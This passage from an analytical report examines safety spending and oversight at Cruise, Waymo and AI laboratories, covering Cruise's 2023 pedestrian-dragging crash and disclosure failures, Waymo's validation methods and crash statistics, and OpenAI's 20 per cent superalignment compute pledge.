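Cruise had 40 engineers when GM bought it and almost 4,000 employees by 2023, according to Mathews (2024), which draws on interviews with 11 former employees and contract workers. Cruise opened its driverless cars to the public in February 2022. At first, California let it run the service only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and at less than 30 mph, Fortune (2022) reported. By the end of that year, it had 70 cars in San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger transport, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in the city at any time of day. The commission had previously limited Cruise's paid driverless rides to certain areas at night (CPUC, 2023).

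Cruise also needed permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had allowed it to run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. A week after the commission's decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, and the DMV halved the number of cars it allowed, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). Cruise kept expanding in other cities and was already offering limited service in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami.

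GM put $592 million into Cruise in 2017. By 2023 Cruise was spending an average of $588 million a quarter, 42 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The New York Times' *G.M.’s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023). That is about $2.4 billion a year, four times the 2017 figure. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* put Cruise's operating losses since 2016 at more than $10 billion, against less than $500 million in revenue. Neither GM nor Cruise appears to have published separate figures for safety and capability spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether the share spent on safety rose or fell as Cruise's budget grew.

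The cars also depended on a large support staff. When Cruise stopped driverless operations, it had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers per car, and workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to New York Times figures quoted by Nexa (2023). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the intervention figure measured how often cars opened a remote assistance session, and that cars often resolved the problem before anyone looked, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. The remote staff worked in Arizona, could not steer the cars and did not supervise them continuously, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024).

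### Safety staff and internal warnings

The engineer Steven Shladover argued in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that Cruise, unlike other leading robotaxi developers, had no chief safety officer and no effective safety management system. Cruise did have safety staff, though no published headcount shows how many, and GM's head of product safety met regularly with several of Cruise's senior leaders.

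Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews that Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch, over billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands with human drivers. This person said that in the early days Cruise shrank or stopped the fleet over even small problems. Another said the cars "were not ready" and that staff had said so, pointing to the number of unwanted incidents in an internal database. A third person said that in 2023 the company was aiming for $150 million in annual revenue and that Vogt was making deployment decisions on the fly.

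Cruise's cars might not take additional care around children, according to an internal safety assessment obtained by the news site The Intercept (Gizmodo, 2023). In one test, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Cruise replied that its cars might hit a child once every 300 million miles, that it had since improved on this figure, and that no such collision had happened on the road (Newsio, 2023). The Intercept also reported that Cruise had run fewer driverless cars during the day so that they would encounter fewer children.

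These documents suggest Cruise was better than Uber at finding hazards. Its staff had tested for this one, estimated the risk and written it down, all of which costs money. But nobody responsible for safety seems to have had the authority to keep the cars off the road until engineers fixed the problem.

### The crash

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators and the media. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two firms' reports.

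At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The software predicted that she would leave the lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in it. Koopman considers this acceleration inconsistent with California's road rules.

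Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph. Its driver fled. The Cruise software had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

About two seconds after the Nissan hit her, the woman entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. According to Exponent, the car could have avoided her by braking at once. The software took about half a second to send the command, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph, to 18.6 mph, when it hit her and ran over her with a front wheel. When it published the law firm's report, Cruise said the car had "unavoidably struck her". That is true only if no car could reasonably be expected to react faster. Koopman accepts that a real system needs some time to respond, but thinks that even slightly earlier braking would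 probably have reduced her injuries.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet before her body made a wheel slip, which led the software to stop the car. It came to rest with a rear tyre on her legs. If the wheel had not slipped, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet.

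### Why the car moved again

Carrier Management reported that Exponent found the car made its last movement because the software wrongly identified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own location.

The software could not track her reliably after the Nissan hit her, and the car's body hid much of her from its lidar just before the second impact. The collision detection system then wrongly registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after this kind of side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop if the system had correctly identified a frontal impact. It moved partly because a mapping error kept the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane.

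Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the problem lay in how Cruise had designed the system. The car requested remote help but did not wait for an answer, and it was already pulling over when staff connected within five seconds. A rule requiring the car to stay still after hitting a possible pedestrian until a person had checked the scene would have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen to have its cars pull over quickly because the city and the public had criticised stalled cars for blocking traffic, though the published reports don't confirm this. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

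### What Cruise left out

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". Nobody pointed out the dragging, and internet problems probably stopped officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the car moved again.

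The DMV's account is less favourable to Cruise. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video the department was shown ended at the first stop, and that it learned from another agency that the car had then moved again, dragging the pedestrian. The department received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

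Cruise also omitted the dragging from two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, although it gave the agency the full video on 3 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise submitted the first report that mentioned the dragging on 3 November, after the suspension.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Its report is a limited guide to how Cruise managed safety, because the review excluded the company's safety processes, according to a passage Luu quotes in notes on the report. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included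 GM and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report therefore cannot settle whether GM pressed Cruise to expand too quickly.

### Penalties and the end of funding

Cruise's fines were small. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. Two months later Cruise admitted a criminal charge of filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise met their conditions. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported that the state utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500. The three fines total about $2.1 million, roughly what GM spent on Cruise every eight hours in 2023. Cruise also paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

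Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. It withdrew its cars across the United States, and Vogt resigned. GM laid off about 900 people, or 24 per cent of Cruise's staff, and cut the company's annual budget by $1 billion. In May 2024, Cruise was only starting to test cars again, in Phoenix and with safety drivers.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and combine Cruise's technical staff with its own to work on personal vehicles. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition, and did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM's explanation is plausible, since Cruise had lost billions before October 2023 and might have failed anyway. But the crash and the suspension had made it harder for Cruise to compete, because it spent months off the road while Waymo was expanding.

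### More safety oversight on a smaller budget

After the crash, Cruise created the post of chief safety officer and gave it to Steve Kenner, previously Ford's global director of automotive safety. Kenner could veto any step in returning cars to the road, even if people were driving them. GM's head of product safety joined his meetings with NHTSA. The agency's order required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, its traffic violations and the safety measures it would use to decide whether to expand or reduce operations. The agreement with prosecutors added a safety compliance programme.

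Cruise was adding this oversight while its total budget was shrinking, and a shrinking budget can make the share spent on safety misleading. If safety had received 5 per cent of a $2.4 billion budget, or $120 million, and GM had then cut the total to $1.4 billion without changing safety spending, the safety share would have risen to almost 9 per cent. Kenner's veto would add very little to safety spending, although it addressed the weakness that the documents about children had exposed.

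### What the market and regulators punished

Cruise supports the argument that companies have good commercial reasons to spend on safety. One injury, and the way managers handled it, led to the loss of a permit within weeks and helped to end a programme that had cost billions. Even a large increase in the safety budget would have been cheap by comparison. Keeping a safety driver in 200 cars around the clock would take about 840 people working 40 hours a week. At $80,000 each, they would cost about $67 million a year, or 3 per cent of what GM was spending on the programme. The larger drawback would have been commercial, because a taxi with a paid driver has little advantage over an ordinary one.

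It is less certain that Cruise was punished for spending too little on safety. Koopman writes that the DMV suspended the permits arguably more because it felt deceived than because of the crash. A company could conclude from this that it should be more candid with regulators and leave its safety budget unchanged. Still, the first ground in the DMV's order was the car's behaviour, and full disclosure on 3 October might also have led to restrictions, as the fire-truck collision had in August.

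The incentives were also weaker before the crash than after it. Cruise had a revenue target and a parent company that wanted results. San Francisco officials complained for months, but they had no power over Cruise's permits, and the expansion continued. The DMV's cut to the fleet did not change the strategy either. After a Cruise test car collided with a motorcycle in 2017, the company grounded its fleet for at least several hours while engineers investigated, according to The Information. After the far more serious crash in 2023, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, and Vogt and the chief operating officer decided to keep it running.

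The penalty was quick partly because the harm was easy to trace. The car was identifiable, there was video of the event, and a regulator could withdraw the company's permit. These conditions may not hold for AI laboratories. The threat of such a penalty had not been enough to make Cruise cautious, even though Uber's fatal crash in Tempe five years earlier had shown how much damage a single failure could do to a self-driving programme.

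## Waymo: how safety work is organised and what is known of its cost

Waymo kept expanding after Uber and Cruise gave up. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, roughly 100 million of them in the previous six months. Waymo is a better test of the precedent than either of the failed programmes because it has described its safety methods in some detail and regularly publishes its crash record. Its spending on safety is much harder to establish.

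### The driving model and the systems that check it

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems built from one large AI model. The Driver plans the car's movements, the Simulator creates artificial traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic grades its driving.

The underlying model uses two components to process a scene. A fast one combines data from cameras, lidar and radar to locate objects. A slower one, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the slower component can prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even though the lane may be clear. The model then predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. The full-size version is too big to run on board, so Waymo uses it to train smaller models that can run there.

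Waymo's simulations are "closed-loop", meaning the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. If the Driver brakes sharply, the simulated car behind it brakes too, whereas in a replay of recorded traffic it would carry on. The Driver learns in the Simulator by trial and error, with rewards for good actions and penalties for bad ones. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It looks for dangerous or illegal driving and uncomfortable braking.

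When the Critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. It then tests the retrained Driver in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety staff and procedures have found no unreasonable risk.

On the road, a separate validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent. It also says that without the Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Driver and the Critic come from the same underlying model, so they could miss the same problems. Neither of Waymo's posts explains how the company guards against this.

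### Approving new places and new kinds of road

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists four changes for which the company needs a formal decision that its cars are ready: new software, a major hardware change, the removal of the safety driver and any significant expansion of the operating domain. For each decision, experts weigh the results of several kinds of test.

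One of these tests compares the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo then sets out the evidence for release in a safety case and examines whether its approval process is adequate.

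When Waymo enters a new city, it runs trials on a closed course and then tests in phases on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In some states it also needs official permission. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the California DMV announced stricter readiness criteria for permits and new standards for the remote staff who assist the cars.

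Freeways have been the hardest recent test of this process. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them without passengers. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026, after incidents that included cars entering construction zones. It also recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

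*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo again paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so the regulator stepped in before anyone was hurt, unlike with Uber or Cruise. If Waymo followed its own rules, it had judged its cars ready for freeways at least twice, once before the launch and once after the update. Expanding the operating domain had created safety problems that Waymo either missed in testing or failed to fix.

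### Why proof becomes more expensive

Waymo relies heavily on simulation because proving safety on the road takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND.

Suppose a car has a fixed chance F of causing a death in any given mile. The chance that it completes n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be confident at level C that the true rate is below F, a developer needs a run of miles long enough that a car as dangerous as F would have completed it with a probability of only 1 − C. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C for n gives:

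n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost equal to −F, so the formula becomes:

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so F, the death rate per mile, is 0.0000000109. For 95 per cent confidence, n is −ln(0.05) divided by F, or about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance, with a 5 per cent chance of causing none.

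Halving F doubles the distance, and a target ten times safer needs ten times as many miles. The table assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, as in Kalra and Paddock's example. The wage column assumes one safety driver per car at $40 an hour.

| Target (deaths per 100 million miles) | Miles needed without a death | Time for 100 cars | Safety drivers' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (US average in 2013) | 275 million | 12.5 years | $440 million |
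| 0.109 (ten times safer) | 2.75 billion | 125 years | $4.4 billion |
| 0.0109 (a hundred times safer) | 27.5 billion | 1,250 years | $44 billion |

These are minimum distances, because a single death would mean driving further. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above. The basic problem was already known. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND report ignored two aerospace predecessors almost 25 years older.

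In the formula, the distance required depends on the safety target, not on the quality of the car. If the target stays at the human average, a better car is easier to prove safe, because it is more likely to complete 275 million miles without a death. Waymo also points out that larger differences between two crash rates reach statistical significance sooner. Proof becomes more expensive when the developer or the public raises the target as the cars improve.

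The safety standard will probably rise as fleets grow, because a fleet ten times larger with the same death rate per mile will kill ten times as many people a year. To keep yearly deaths constant, the developer has to cut the rate by a factor of ten and then prove the lower rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

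Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit a year earlier, wrote in *Building for scale* (2021) that "the burden of evidence must grow as exposure increases". A few hundred hours of testing might be enough for a demonstration, but not for a large commercial fleet. Aurora's safety case also applies only to a particular operating domain, so the company has to extend it whenever the domain grows.

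However, a company can gather more evidence without spending proportionally more. Aurora wants to trace the effect of each change closely enough to avoid retesting the whole system. A company with a driverless service also collects evidence on rides that passengers pay for. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 2.75 billion in about 14 years, without paying safety drivers. Miles driven before launch are the most expensive, and simulation replaces many of them. Road testing can't provide all the evidence needed to approve a large fleet in advance, since that evidence comes mostly from running one.

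### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It takes the data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and the data on human crashes from police records. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32 per cent of them go unreported.

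Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. The percentage is uncertain because there were so few crashes. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would be between 85 and 99 per cent if the human figure is right.

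The method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's latest figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against an expected 404. The reduction is smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

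The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies must report scrapes that most people would ignore, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that this was true of 159 of the 736 incidents across all companies, and 64 of those 159 involved driverless Waymo cars.

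A third approach uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the company and the insurer Swiss Re. In that study, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims even when compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers |
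|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% (95% interval: 60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with non-fatal injuries | 81% (95% interval: 68–89%) |
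| Insurance claims study | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% |
| Insurance claims study | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% |

All three approaches indicate that Waymo crashes much less often than human drivers on city streets. The size of the difference is less certain, partly because estimates of the human crash rate vary so much. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues arrive at 1.49. The gap is wider in San Francisco, at 6.71 against 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busier areas. The two studies also cover different areas and years.

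Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55 per cent below even the IIHS researchers' lower human rate. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, whose count includes every alleged injury, while the human count leaves out unreported crashes. Waymo's choice of benchmark therefore affects the headline percentages but not the direction of the result.

The independent results are also uneven. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35 per cent below the human rate. In Austin it was 3 per cent above the human rate, but the sample was small. Waymo had three such crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether its rate was better or worse than that of human drivers.

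Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Nearly half the miles they now drive in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. This probably makes Waymo's driving look somewhat safer in the injury figures than it is. It cannot explain most of the difference, because Waymo finds a similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

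Reimer objects that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven several years ago may be weak evidence about today's cars. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology, and that recent miles make up much of the total. More than a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026, which supports the reply. But the comparisons leave out freeways, so they don't cover the problem that led to California's ban.

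None of the studies can yet show whether Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers. The company accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed, but that figure applies to a system that stays the same and has had no deaths, and RAND used the national death rate for all roads.

Teoh and colleagues add that beating human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes two opposite conclusions from the evidence so far. A neurosurgeon compared the cars to a treatment so effective that doctors would stop the trial early and give it to everyone, while a critic of the industry argued that a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted. The critic's comparison is weak without a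 control group, which here is human drivers, because deaths in a trial count against a drug only if they are more common among the patients who take it.

The trend may matter more than the level in judging whether safety keeps up with capability. Two earlier studies, using different methods, put the reduction at 64 per cent for Google's original test programme and 55 per cent for Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues take their own figure of 68 per cent as a sign that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it develops the technology and expands. Total harm can still rise. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the number of Waymo crashes in the city tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

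### What share of Waymo's spending goes on safety?

These results do not show how much Waymo spent to achieve them. The company's two descriptions of its AI system contain no budget, staffing or compute figures, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of its resources goes to safety or whether that share has risen.

A breakdown would in any case depend heavily on how Waymo classified the work. The Simulator trains the Driver and also tests it before release. The Critic finds dangerous driving, but its grades are also training material, and some of them concern comfort. Suppose a similar company spends $100 million in the following way:

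| Part of the programme | Cost | Makes the driving better | Checks that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model | $40 million | Yes | No |
| Simulator | $30 million | Yes | Yes |
| Critic | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| Road testing before launch | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| On-board validation layer | $5 million | No | Yes |
| Readiness reviews and safety case | $5 million | No | Yes |

The safety share is 10 per cent if safety spending includes only work whose sole purpose is safety, and 60 per cent if it includes everything that helps to check the car. Larsen and Dean's rule for AI laboratories, which counts anything that improves capability as capability spending, would give the lower figure. The company could report a sixfold increase in its safety share by switching from the narrower definition to the broader one, without changing what it spends.

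Waymo could narrow the range of estimates for its safety spending by recording how many hours the Simulator runs for training and how many for release tests. This would separate the compute costs reasonably well, but the two uses overlap. When a release test reveals a fault, engineers use the result to improve the next version, so money spent on proving safety also pays for better driving.

Waymo contrasts itself with AI developers that "optimize for capability first and layer on safety later", and says safety is part of how it designs the whole system. This is partly true, since a robotaxi that regularly hits people doesn't work as a product. But the claim is also convenient for a company that wants the public to trust it, because it allows almost any engineering expense to count as safety.

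Waymo's safety work has probably grown in absolute terms, since the company has more cities to assess, more software versions to approve and far more driving to review than it had five years ago. It may not have grown faster than the rest of the budget, because much of it has also become cheaper. The Critic reviews driving automatically, so engineers can concentrate on the most difficult cases, and the same Simulator can serve every city. IIHS researchers reviewed 977 incidents manually and concluded that reading each description was unsustainable as fleets grow. A company that automates such work could check more miles every year while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

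### Tesla, end-to-end systems and Waymo's reply

Waymo's rivals dispute whether so many separate safeguards are worth paying for. Tesla relies on cameras and AI, without lidar. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and described such sensors as expensive and unnecessary. Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, Axios reports. They hope that more data and better models will provide most of the safety. If they are right, spending on capability is largely spending on safety, and a company that devotes a growing share of its budget to separate checks is wasting money.

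Waymo's own experience is a serious argument for the approach. The company once used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but they became impossible to maintain at scale. It now uses fewer, larger models and relies on data instead of many of its engineers' assumptions. Better general models have also improved its driving in unusual situations.

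Waymo replies that a large model should not be the only safeguard. Engineers cannot easily tell how a pure end-to-end system reached a decision. Waymo's own model also produces intermediate results, such as the positions of objects and the layout of the road, which other software can check. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car has no equivalent of refreshing the page. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. EMMA, an end-to-end system Waymo built for research, needed a lot of computing power, could process only a few image frames at a time and did not use lidar or radar.

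Thirumalai argued that AI cannot respond to what its sensors miss. He showed Mathews and a conference audience footage in which lidar had detected people about to step into the road when the cameras had not. A few clips chosen by the company don't show how often this happens or how many crashes the extra sensors prevent. Axios notes that Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument, because stricter standards would favour the company with the most test data.

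California's freeway ban complicates Waymo's case because the company's cars drove into construction zones despite having lidar, radar, detailed maps and a validation layer. If the sensors detected the closures but the software did not recognise them as closures, a better model might have helped more than another sensor. A stricter independent check might have been enough if the software misread the signs of a closure only occasionally.

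Crash data could eventually settle the dispute. Thirumalai said that if a rival matched Waymo's safety at Waymo's scale with a different system, "We'll take that." Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Under the RAND report's formula, a rival would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was safer than human drivers, and about 270 million to show that it was at least as safe as Waymo. Tesla said at the end of July 2025 that it had driven 7,000 miles.

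## OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge and Anthropic's 6 per cent figure

None of the three self-driving companies appears to have published a safety share, but two AI laboratories have published a percentage for part of their safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research had taken about 6 per cent of its research compute during one week in July. The two figures are shares of different totals, and only Anthropic's measures compute actually used.

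### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its pledge along with a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research there. The team was to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, which OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade. The company admitted that it had no way to steer or control such a system and gave itself four years to find one.

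The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power, the South China Morning Post reported. If that worked, the team could do more research by adding chips, much as an ordinary laboratory does by adding staff. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new team added fewer people than its launch might suggest, because most of the previous alignment team moved into it.

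OpenAI announced that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought or rented later would not count. Some readers missed this limit, including the South China Morning Post, whose headline described the mission as taking up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. That would be a much larger promise if it also applied to every later year.

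### Why a share of a fixed amount shrinks

Suppose a company has one unit of compute in 2023 and its capacity triples every year. After three years it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 units. Twenty per cent of the 2023 level is still 0.2 units, which is now about 0.7 per cent of the total. More generally, if a company pledges a share s of today's compute and its capacity multiplies by g each year, the pledge is worth this much of its capacity after t years:

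share after t years = s / gᵗ

Tripling is a realistic rate. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. Computing capacity probably grows faster than spending, since newer chips do more work per dollar. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion a year. If Anthropic had pledged an amount equal to a fifth of its 2023 compute spending to safety each year, it would now owe about $87 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of its current compute spending.

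OpenAI also left the timing of its pledge open. According to Quartz, one person familiar with the team said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". A third possibility was 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows how much compute the team would have received under each reading if OpenAI's capacity had been 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in successive years.

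| Reading of the pledge | Share of capacity in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 2023 capacity every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of 2023 capacity every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

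The most generous reading gives the team 40 times as much compute as the least generous.

A company could reasonably pledge a fixed amount of compute, because it knows how much it has already secured and can't be sure how much it will be able to buy later. OpenAI also described superalignment as a problem to solve within four years, and a lump sum is a sensible way to support a project with an end. But the team's methods had to work on whatever OpenAI was building by the end of that period, possibly with 27 times the compute. If testing a method takes more compute on a larger model, a budget fixed in 2023 would cover fewer and fewer tests as models grew.

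### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team instead got far less, through a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to reports that Quartz summarised. OpenAI did not immediately reply to Quartz's request for comment.

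A later investigation by The New Yorker found that the team had received 1 to 2 per cent of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's broader research. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

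Most of what is known about the team's compute comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances. But their accounts agree with each other and with what Leike said under his own name, so the team probably got much less than it had expected.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. If its computing capacity was tripling every year, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 in the team's ten months. If The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent is a share of the compute OpenAI had at the end of that period, the team had the equivalent of 2.5 to 5 per cent of the 2023 level. That is far below 20 per cent a year, but it is close to 5 per cent a year and more than enough under the reading that left most of the compute until the end. The pledge was so vague that OpenAI could leave the team short of chips and still be roughly on schedule under the weakest reading.

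### OpenAI's reply

In a letter published later in 2024, OpenAI wrote that it continued to uphold the commitment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the same message. By this account, the compute was for safety work across the company, not for one team.

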